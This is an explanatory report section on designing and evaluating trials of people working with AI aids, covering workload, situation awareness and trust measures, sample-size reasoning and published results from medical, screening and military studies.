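### Workload

The most common workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their own performance, effort and frustration. Each scale runs from 0 to 100, and a higher score means a greater load or, on the performance scale, worse performance. In the original version, people also choose which factor in each of the 15 possible pairs contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose a factor becomes its weight.

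Suppose an analyst gives these answers:

| Factor | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 4 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 80 | 5 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 |

The weighted score is 66. Many testers skip the weights and take a simple average, which here is 52. Both versions are common, so a report has to state which one the testers used.

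NASA-TLX is quick and cheap, but it relies on people's memory of the work. An analyst who was overwhelmed for three minutes of a quiet eight-hour shift may give the whole shift a low rating. The questionnaire also has no agreed score above which work becomes unsafe, so it is more useful for comparing two ways of doing a job than for judging one. The overall score can hide opposite changes. If an aid reduces mental demand by 30 points and increases frustration by 30, the simple average stays the same.

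Analysts who accept every label without looking will probably report very little workload, so workload scores need to be read alongside accuracy on the images the AI gets wrong. Testers can also give people a small second task, such as pressing a button when a light comes on. Slower responses suggest that the main job leaves less attention to spare, although the second task adds to the workload it is supposed to measure.

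### Situation awareness

Situation awareness means knowing what is going on around you, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests it directly. Testers stop a simulation at unpredictable moments, blank the screens and ask the operator questions, then compare the answers with what was happening in the simulation.

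Suppose operators use AI to follow several vehicles on live drone video. During a pause, testers might ask where the vehicles are, whether the AI is still tracking all of them, and which will reach a junction first. If operators place 90% of the vehicles correctly but notice only half the cases in which the AI has lost one, they know much more about the scene than about the state of the AI. Averaging the two scores to get 70% would hide this difference. Before the trial, testers must work out what operators need to know, because SAGAT only measures knowledge that the questions cover.

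The pauses are the method's main weakness. They interrupt the work, and testers can rarely stop a real operation to ask questions. The questions may teach operators what to watch for, so testers should vary them. SAGAT also tests what people remember after the screen goes blank, and a good operator may choose not to memorise a vehicle's speed because it is always on the display. Testers can instead ask questions while the screens stay on and time the answers, but this adds work at busy moments.

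Good awareness doesn't guarantee good action either. An operator may know that the AI has lost a vehicle but have no quick way to find it again. SAGAT can help explain a poor result, but testers still have to measure whether the operator completes the task.

### Trust

Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is what people do with its advice. Testers usually measure trust by asking people how much they agree with statements. Schemmer and colleagues, for example, used a seven-point scale for statements such as "I think I can trust the AI."

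More than 60 questionnaires measure trust in automation, robots and computers, and their reliability and validity vary widely, according to Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*. Some produce a single trust score, while others separate the reasons for trust, such as whether the person thinks the system is competent or follows the right rules. Short questionnaires suit repeated use during a task. Long ones collect more detail but can tire people and lead them to answer carelessly. In its 2022 report, the National Academies considered measures of workload and situation awareness much better established than those of trust, and called for research on whether the trust measures are reliable and valid.

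Even a well-designed questionnaire captures only what people consciously think, and their behaviour may differ for several reasons. An overloaded analyst may accept labels from an AI they distrust because they have no time to check them. Another may trust the AI in general but reject a particular label after spotting a red cross on the vehicle's roof. Someone who is very confident in their own judgement may rate the AI highly and still ignore it. An analyst may also trust an AI because it agrees with them, even when it does so by making the same mistakes.

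In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they were more willing to rely on an AI followed its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so their stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice. In the hotel-review experiment, explanations raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, a result at the edge of statistical significance, while average trust barely changed (4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them). A test team that used only the trust questionnaire would have concluded that the explanations made no difference.

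A single trust score can also combine tasks that a system does well with tasks it does badly. In the 2003 Iraq war, the Patriot missile defence system intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged, but it also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Razin and Alexander write that the operators had time to examine the tracks and stop both engagements, but had been trained to trust the system. Their trust was reasonable when the target was a missile, but not when the system had mistaken an aircraft for one.

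Testers could check whether the vehicle analysts' confidence in the AI is justified, as the National Academies committee wanted, by asking them how likely each label is to be right and comparing their answers with the AI's record in the same conditions. Being asked may make analysts check more carefully, so testers should include the question for only some images and compare how often analysts overrule the AI with and without the question.

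## Designing a trial with real users

Two test teams can apply the same measures to the same aid and reach opposite conclusions because they chose different people, images or comparisons. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 trials of people making decisions with an algorithm's help. Three-quarters took place in a laboratory or used made-up cases. The medians were 89 participants per trial and 28 decisions per person. Fewer than one in five trials examined whether the algorithm's effect changed as people got used to it.

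### Who takes part and what they learn first

US law defines operational testing as a way to learn whether equipment suits "typical military users", according to *Should you Rely on That AI?*, a report by ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory, on a 2021 workshop. Many researchers instead recruit crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay. In *Top Ten Recommendations for the Development and Assessment of AI Systems*, Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2022) accept some novices as participants but insist on including experienced operators.

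Crowd workers can respond to AI differently from real users. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) gave practising tutors and crowd workers the same questions about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, the crowd workers answered wrongly 76% of the time and the tutors 66%. Without AI suggestions, the two groups did not differ significantly. Some crowd workers also click at random instead of doing the task. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) found that 21 of the 57 people in their first experiment had done this.

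Volunteers from the right profession can instead make a system look too safe. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of medical studies, reports that experts and self-confident users were less likely to follow wrong AI advice. If only the army unit's best analysts volunteer, the vehicle-labelling aid will look safer than it is. The unit should therefore draw names at random from its roster. If a third of its analysts have less than a year's experience, about four of the 12 in a trial should too.

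Participants should get the same training as real users, because even a short briefing can affect the result. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, researchers first showed the readers five scans, all with correct AI marks, to build trust. That is reasonable in a study of how AI misleads people, but in an acceptance trial it could lead analysts to rely on the AI too much. A warning can have the opposite effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had been told that the AI could err reported noticing errors, compared with 82% of the others.

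### Which images they see

An analyst who labels 100 images with an AI that is 85% accurate will see about 15 AI errors. A more accurate AI gives testers even fewer to study. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* compared two ways of presenting AI advice and found no significant difference in how often people followed wrong advice. The paper suggests that the study may have had too few wrong-advice cases to detect one.

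Testers can deal with this by including extra AI errors (oversampling), as in the hotel-review experiment, and then reweighting the results. Suppose they give each analyst 30 images that the AI gets wrong and 70 that it gets right. If analysts again label 35% of the AI-wrong images and 95% of the AI-right images correctly, their raw score is 77%. To estimate the score in normal use, testers count each AI-wrong image as half an image (15% divided by 30%) and each AI-right image as 1.21 images (85% divided by 70%), which raises the score to 86%. Testers should pick the 30 errors at random from all those the AI made, since a set of obvious mistakes would inflate the analysts' score.

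Experiments support the concern that extra errors change people's behaviour in ways that reweighting can't correct. Matzen and colleagues varied a mock AI's accuracy from 50% to 95% and found that people were less likely to notice its errors when it was very accurate. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people who had seen one error bid an average of $0.27 to use an AI tool, while those who had seen five bid $0.21. Suppose that, after seeing twice the usual number of errors, the vehicle analysts score 45% on the AI-wrong images and 93% on the rest. The reweighted total would still be about 86%, but the trial would overstate their score on AI errors by 10 points. A smaller group working at the normal error rate can show whether this is happening.

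Another method uses cases that are harder for people but keeps the AI's error rate normal. *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging* used a set of 250 brain scans, 130 of them difficult. Researchers sampled the set so that the AI performed about as well on it as on the full collection.

Testers can also invent the AI's errors, as Matzen and colleagues did. Real errors tend to occur on unusual images, which makes it hard to tell whether the wrong label or the image misled a participant. With invented errors, testers can show the same image with the correct label to some participants and a wrong one to others. But invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, so an acceptance trial should mainly use real ones.

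### Which conditions to compare

| Design | What it controls | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups: some analysts have the aid and others don't | Experience with the aid can't affect unaided work | Needs many analysts, because the groups may differ in skill |
| Crossover: every analyst works both ways, in random order | Differences in skill between analysts | Dropouts, and habits that carry over |
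| Random by image: the aid appears on a random half of the images | Differences in skill and changes over time | Analysts get only half the normal exposure to the aid |
| Staggered: analysts start and stop using the aid at different times | Separates the effect of first use from that of habit | A long trial with many analysts |

*A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software* used a crossover design to test software for detecting prostate cancer. Each of 16 radiologists read 30 scans, half with the AI and half without. Four weeks later, they read the same scans again with the halves swapped. The gap, called a washout, gives people time to forget the cases, but some participants may drop out during it. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 17 of 68 participants did not return after a 28-day washout. If the people who leave are the ones who disliked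 the aid, the remaining results will make it look better than it is.

A washout period cannot remove what people have learned, so the order of the conditions matters. In *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI*, three radiologists read every scan without the AI and then, a month later, with it. Practice could therefore explain part of any improvement. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a company experiment, the control group worked in the morning and the treatment group in the afternoon, so the time of day could have affected the comparison.

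Medical researchers often use a multi-reader multi-case design, in which several readers interpret many of the same cases. The analysis allows for differences among both readers and cases, so that the results can apply to new readers and new cases. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* cites advice to use at least four readers for this purpose, and preferably more. Testers can combine the design with a crossover, but it can take a lot of the readers' time. If 12 analysts each labelled all 400 vehicle images once with the aid and once without, each would need more than seven hours. Testers can reduce this with a split-plot design, in which different groups of readers get different cases.

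Randomising by image is convenient because each analyst can be compared with and without the aid on the same day. However, Wang and Baiocchi show that it gives biased results if people's behaviour changes with exposure to the aid. Suppose that, after long use, analysts agree with an 85% accurate AI 20 percentage points more often than they did at first. If the task has only two possible answers and agreement rises equally whether the AI is right or wrong, their accuracy rises by 14 points (20 × 0.85 − 20 × 0.15). In Wang and Baiocchi's model, analysts who get the aid on only half the images would develop half of this habit, so the trial would understate the aid's long-term benefit by 7 points.

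Wang and Baiocchi propose a staggered design, the "stepped double wedge", to measure such changes. Suppose that in the third month analysts who have never had the aid score 80%, those using it for the first time score 84%, and those who have used it throughout score 86%. The immediate effect is 4 points, and habit adds 2. If analysts who have just lost the aid score 77%, using it has reduced their unaided skill by 3 points. None of the simpler designs separates all these effects so directly. But in simulations of growing automation bias, the staggered design needed at least about 175 participants to estimate the overall effect more accurately than randomising by image when habit was strong, and about 3,700 when it was weak.

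Whatever the design, testers should record what the AI would have advised the people who work without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a trial that did this. When the AI was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Doctors who did not see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 (40%), a difference small enough to be due to chance. Without the record of unseen advice, the researchers might have blamed the AI for all 29 errors.

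### How many analysts and how many images

Suppose 12 analysts each label 400 images, with six analysts using the aid and six working without it. A tester who treats the 4,800 judgements as independent would report a margin of error of about 2 percentage points for the aid's benefit. The true margin could easily be 11 points, because judgements by the same analyst resemble each other. A good analyst is right more often than average across all 400 images, and three good analysts may end up in the same group by chance.

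Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, which is 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of judgements per analyst and *ρ* is the correlation between judgements by the same analyst. With 400 judgements per analyst and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 399 × 0.05 = 20.95. The trial's 4,800 judgements therefore contain about as much information as 4,800 / 20.95 = 229 independent ones. A correlation of 0.05 is larger than it sounds, because for analysts who average 80% it means that their individual long-run scores have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

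| Analysts | Images each | Judgements | Design effect | Equivalent independent judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 400 | 4,800 | 20.95 | 229 |
| 12 | 800 | 9,600 | 40.95 | 234 |
| 24 | 200 | 4,800 | 10.95 | 438 |
| 24 | 400 | 9,600 | 20.95 | 458 |
| 48 | 100 | 4,800 | 5.95 | 807 |

Doubling the number of images adds the equivalent of only five judgements, while doubling the number of analysts doubles the information. More images make each analyst's score more precise but don't show how analysts outside the trial would perform. At this correlation, one analyst can never provide more information than 20 independent judgements, however many images they label.

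To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 80% to 86%, testers would need about 32 analysts per group if each labels 400 images, or 37 if each labels 100. At 40 seconds per image without the aid and 25 seconds with it, the first design would take 231 hours of labelling in total and the second would take 67. In the second design, testers should still spread all 400 images across the analysts, because a trial with only ten AI errors can't show how people handle other kinds of error, no matter how many analysts take part.

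The correlation is rarely known in advance, and 0.05 may be too low. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) allowed for correlations from 0.1 to 0.4 and aimed to recruit 250 clinicians. At 0.2, the 4,800 vehicle judgements would give only as much information as 59 independent ones. A small pilot can give a rough estimate of the correlation.

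A crossover trial largely avoids the problem because it compares each analyst's performance with and without the aid. Suppose the 12 analysts each label 200 images with the aid and 200 without, and the aid's benefit varies between analysts with a standard deviation of 4 points. The margin of error is then about 3.5 points, so a gain of 6 points would be clear.

### From the laboratory to the field

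A laboratory trial leaves out much of the job. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked students to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. They kept the AI's real accuracy of about 93%, so its errors were realistically rare. But the students did the task online for course credit, and their mistakes could not make a traveller miss a flight or let the wrong person cross a border.

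The army unit could add realism in stages. Analysts might start with stored images in a quiet room, then work a simulated shift with radio traffic and deadlines, and then take part in a field exercise in which the testers know what every vehicle is. ARLIS also recommends collecting data unobtrusively once a system is in use. But in live operations, testers often don't know the right answers, and planting an error could get someone killed. The testers can begin by running the aid in the background, without showing analysts its labels.

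An analyst who has the aid may also tell an unaided colleague what it gets wrong. When this is likely, Wang and Baiocchi suggest assigning everyone at a site, or in another type of cluster, to the same condition. But people at the same site tend to resemble each other, so the design effect applies again, and assigning two sites of 30 analysts provides much less information than assigning 60 analysts individually.

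Before relying on a simulator, testers need to check it against the real setting. They could have the same analysts handle similar situations in the simulator and in a field exercise. If analysts catch 35% of AI errors in the simulator and 22% in the exercise, the simulator results are too high to use for setting a pass mark. They may still be good enough for choosing between two screen designs, if the design that does better in the simulator also does better in the exercise.

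### Simulating the users as well

Some researchers simulate the people too. *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) models a vehicle crossing a minefield and compares different ways of dividing the work between person and AI. Enlarging the map alone greatly changed how some arrangements performed relative to others. Testers could use such a model to decide which situations to try with people, but it can't show how people would behave, because its simulated human follows rules the researchers wrote, such as becoming more "paranoid" after a run of clear roads.

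Language models can act as users with less scripting, but they are often too easy to please. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play customers dealing with the same AI agent. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers tended to give all the details at once and rarely got angry. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people.

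Testers can't correct for the errors simulated users introduce by subtracting a fixed amount, because the errors go in both directions. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users overstated an agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. The simulations were also least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

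Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested whether language models could reproduce people's decisions about whether to rely on an AI's answer or look it up. The best model's reliance rates differed from people's by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its estimates of how reliance varied between subjects, such as law and mathematics, were off by 8.3 points, while assuming no variation would have been off by only 4.6. Wang and Hu used fairly small open models, and stronger ones may do better, but Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models did not reliably behave more like people.

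### How trials mislead

| Problem | Effect on the result | Sign in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Expert volunteers | The trial overstates how many AI errors users catch | Volunteers' unaided scores are above the unit's usual level |
| Novelty | People may check a new aid unusually carefully | Early and late sessions give different results |
| No time pressure | Analysts catch errors they would miss at work | They take longer per image than on a normal shift |
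| A model replaced midway | The average describes neither version | Scores with the aid jump on one date, but unaided scores don't |
| Simulated users in place of people | The AI seems easier to work with | The "users" vary little and seldom complain |
| Unaided participants secretly use AI | The aid's benefit looks smaller | Their mistakes match those of the AI they used unusually often |

Testers can see these signs only if they collect the right data, including dates, response times and the AI's hidden advice. An average can easily hide them. If analysts catch 40% of AI errors in the first week and 20% in the fourth, an average of 30% overstates the rate the unit should expect later. The unit would need a longer trial to find out whether the decline continues.

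Preventing a change of model during the trial is better than detecting it afterwards. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixing the model version for the whole study. With a commercial chatbot, testers may need the supplier's agreement to do this. If the supplier won't agree, they should at least record the version used for each answer and report the results separately for each version.

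### When a full trial costs too much

A slow trial is a serious problem when developers retrain a model every few weeks. Hoffman and colleagues describe a senior US official who said the military had lost enthusiasm for experiments because many had cost too much and taken too long, and their data were out of date by the time they arrived. A trial can be short, however: in the example with 37 analysts per group, each would spend about an hour or less on labelling, plus training. Finding 74 analysts would probably be harder than finding the time, but a unit with only 12 could use a crossover.

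The 33 guidelines call for a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, a tenth of the usual 0.05. That would raise the number of analysts needed per group from 32 to about 54, adding to the cost of the trial. The stricter threshold makes sense for a finding that other people will build on, but a unit deciding whether to buy one aid can reasonably accept more risk of a false positive.

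Hoffman and colleagues recommend small studies that each test a specific idea. They argue that if ten participants show no clear gain, something is very wrong with the design. Whether that holds depends on how the participants are compared. In the vehicle example, a crossover with ten analysts would measure the gain to within about 4 points, so a gain of 6 would probably show. With two groups of five, the margin of error would be more than 12 points, so a good aid could easily appear useless.

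Testers can also save money by comparing new results with old records. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study of 18 operators on AWACS radar aircraft who tried a redesigned workstation. After about five hours with it, their performance was notably better than the archived results for the old one, which they had used for hundreds of hours. Their inexperience with the new workstation makes the improvement more convincing. But without a group using the old workstation at the same time, testers can't easily rule out other explanations, such as easier scenarios.

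Simulated users may be enough for early design decisions. *Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations* (2026) offers them for this purpose, not as a replacement for studies with people. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users to compare many versions of an agent, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. This saves time, but the simulated comparison may eliminate a version that people would have liked.

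*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot with volunteers, proposes giving up statistical tests altogether. It recommends that studies of how much AI helps people describe in detail how their behaviour changes, and argues that regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer from such studies. Watching five analysts closely could show why they miss the AI's errors, which a score can't explain. But the army unit has to accept or refuse the aid, and a trial with five analysts can't show whether the aid meets a requirement of 5 points.

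## What trials of people working with AI have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well the two did together. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

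The results are in units of Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. People working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people working alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, these differences would be about 6 points and 2 points.

### Who is stronger alone

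The experiments varied widely around these averages. Teams outperformed both people alone and AI alone by 0.46 when people were better at the task than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. One study in the meta-analysis found both results using the same screen design, participant pool and level of AI accuracy.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
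| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The figures fit this explanation. If people and the AI made their errors independently, at least one of them would be right on 88% of the hotel reviews and 95% of the birds. With the AI's help, participants came close to that figure on the birds. On the reviews, where they did little better than chance on their own, they chose so badly between their own judgment and the AI's that they were less accurate than the AI alone. But the study compared different tasks rather than people of different skill at the same task, so something else about hotel reviews could explain the result.

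The type of task also mattered. Teams did 0.27 worse than their better member when choosing from a fixed set of options, but 0.19 better when creating something, such as a text or a picture. Creative work may suit teams because it combines ideas with routine work that people can leave to the AI. However, the creative result came from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance.

Generative AI has not changed the overall pattern so far. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read papers and extract the results. The agents collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People did 0.53 better with generative AI than without it, but teams of people and AI did 0.35 worse than the better of the two alone.

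The larger shortfall is not good evidence that teams have got worse. The confidence intervals of the two estimates overlap, and the new one is 0.20 without eight outlying experiments. The new estimate also comes from only 54 of the 451 experiments, because the others did not report how the AI performed alone. The 0.53 may be too high, since smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished.

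Using AI agents for the work could also have introduced errors. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an agent from another company's model family checked another 30. The second agent agreed with 90% of the decisions made from abstracts and 83% of those made from full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The samples are small, but these checks make it unlikely that extraction errors produced the main result. A bigger limitation is that the analysis accepts only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the experiments probably used models that are now well behind the best.

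In the older experiments, people who were better than the AI still gained clearly from its help. That 2024 result looks less secure now, because in the generative AI experiments, people working with AI beat people working alone by a wide margin only when the AI was stronger. A buyer whose staff are already better than the AI therefore can't count on a benefit.

### Whether users notice that the AI is wrong

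An average gain can hide serious harm when the AI misleads its users. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, looked for this harm with three AI aids that help nurses recognise when a patient is about to have an emergency. The aids included combinations of recommendations and explanations.

*Study offers insights on using AI in health care*, a summary by the American Organization for Nursing Leadership, describes a simulation in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses monitored patients remotely and judged how likely each one was to need urgent care. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%, but inaccurate ones made it fall sharply.

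As with the vehicle-labelling aid, the overall benefit depends on how often the AI is right and how much harm it does when it is wrong. Average scores could understate this harm if the misleading predictions tend to concern the sickest patients.

Morey and colleagues conclude that testers should evaluate the algorithm and its users together. According to Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, they began developing a method for this, Joint Activity Testing, in 2020, mainly for medicine and defence. Their trial does not establish how experienced nurses would perform, because 97% of the participants were students and the 12 licensed nurses were too few to show a difference.

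Experience could greatly affect how often people catch an AI's errors. The radiologists in Campagner and colleagues' data rarely gave up a right answer when the AI's advice was wrong, while the tutors in *AI Knows Best?* usually answered wrongly when the AI's label was wrong, although some of them would have made those mistakes without it. A test team therefore shouldn't assume that an error-catching rate measured in one profession applies to another.

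### What a person adds to a stronger AI

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether chatbots that do well in medical exams can help people decide if they should see a doctor. The 1,298 participants, all adults in the UK, each read one or two of ten scenarios, such as one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They had to name medical conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

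The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots or to a control group. People in the control group could use anything they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
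| Model names one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. When people used them as chatbots, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of cases, and the users named one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers.

The first loss happened partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also misread some messages and gave inconsistent advice. Two users described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

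The second loss was larger. Users often left a relevant condition that the chatbot had mentioned out of their answer. The chatbot made about two suggestions per conversation, only 34% of which were correct, and users were barely better than chance at picking the right ones.

The control group did better than the chatbot users at naming conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users were right, about 47% of the control group would have been. The two groups did about equally well at choosing a course of action. The chatbots therefore did not improve on an internet search, which is the relevant baseline for someone with a headache at home.

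The 95% for the models alone is a less realistic baseline because the researchers gave them complete descriptions written by doctors, whereas a real patient has to work out which symptoms to mention. The AI can get this information only from the patient, and the trial measured how poorly patients and the AI conveyed information to each other.

Tests without real users would not have revealed the problem. On exam questions about the same conditions, some models scored above 80% in cases where their users scored below 20%. When another language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did.

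Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and current models are much stronger. Better medical knowledge alone can't help much with naming conditions, since the old models already named them correctly in 95% of cases. Newer models might do better by asking about missing symptoms and making their main suggestion clearer, but only another trial with people would show this. The participants were also paid £2.25 to imagine their symptoms, and someone in real pain might describe symptoms more fully, or might panic and describe them worse.

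Professional training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which doctors with a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one. In both studies, the AI alone did best. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading. A radiologist and an AI reading the same X-ray can easily make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate tests.

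The vehicle analysts would have the same difficulty with a better AI. Suppose a new version labels 380 of the 400 images correctly, and the analysts correct its wrong labels and reject its right ones at the same rates as before. They would correct 7 errors and introduce 19, finishing with 368 right. To match the AI's accuracy, they could reject no more than 7 of its 380 right labels.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* concludes that when AI is better than people at decisions with checkable answers, people have repeatedly made the results worse unless someone deliberately designed the collaboration. In one exception, reported in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, people with a language model's help beat both baselines on average, possibly because they noticed things about the stock problem that the model had missed.

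Vaccaro and colleagues point out that law, ethics or safety can rule out full automation, however accurate it is, and that the useful comparison is then between people working with AI and people working alone.

### How the work is divided

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI beforehand. Their teams scored 0.22 higher than the better of the person or the AI alone, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the result could easily be chance. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams with some division of labour did better, both against people alone and against the better of the two.

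The clearest benefit from such a division was in breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,934 women aged 40 to 74 within the national screening programme. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also highlighted suspicious areas.

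In a randomized trial, AI-supported mammography reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, from 200 readings per 100 women to about 112, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate*. The radiologists also found 29% more cancers without raising more false alarms.

Screening finds some tumours that would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers isn't automatically a benefit. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. If screening with AI missed dangerous tumours more often, this number should rise. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it.

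Those rates correspond to about 82 cancers in one group and 93 in the other. Chance would often produce a gap of 11 between groups of this size, so the trial doesn't establish the 12% reduction in AusDoc's headline. It does support the more modest claim it was designed to test, that screening with AI is not appreciably worse. AusDoc also reports 27% fewer interval cancers of generally more aggressive types and 21% fewer large ones. These differences are encouraging, but they involve even fewer women.

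Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, was significantly higher with AI than the 73.8% in the standard group, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity can rise even if screening finds no more of the dangerous cancers. For example, screening that finds 74 cancers and misses 26 has a sensitivity of 74%. If it also found 21 cancers that would never have caused harm, its sensitivity would rise to 79%.

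People had a different role in MASAI than in most of the laboratory experiments. The software decided how much attention each mammogram received, and a radiologist still read every one. But the trial compared two complete procedures, so it can't separate the benefit of the risk scores from that of the highlighted areas. It also had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it shows a gain over the existing procedure but doesn't show that radiologists and AI together do better than either would alone. When the final results appeared, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported any, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

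The army unit could try a similar arrangement. One analyst would check every image, and a second would check the 60 images per shift on which the AI's label seemed least reliable. At 25 seconds each, the second check would add 25 minutes to the original 4 hours 10 minutes. The unit would still have to test the arrangement, because only one analyst would check the AI's worst errors if it made them with high confidence.

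### Faster plans and the time to check them

The US Air Force has studied AI in battle management, the work of directing forces during combat, through short experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Companies and military programmers build tools in about two weeks, and crews try them in simulated scenarios.

| Experiment | Comparison | Published result |
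|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | The same staff, first without AI and then with it | Decisions seven times as fast; the AI's errors about as common as people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Crews alone and crews with AI | 30 times as many options; the AI about as accurate as people |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | AI tools and people | 97% of the best tool's plans viable, compared with 48% of people's |

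Practice could explain part of the improvement in the first experiment, though it is unlikely to have made people seven times as fast on its own. The staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. A crossover design, with half the staff using the AI first, would have separated the effect of practice from that of the AI.

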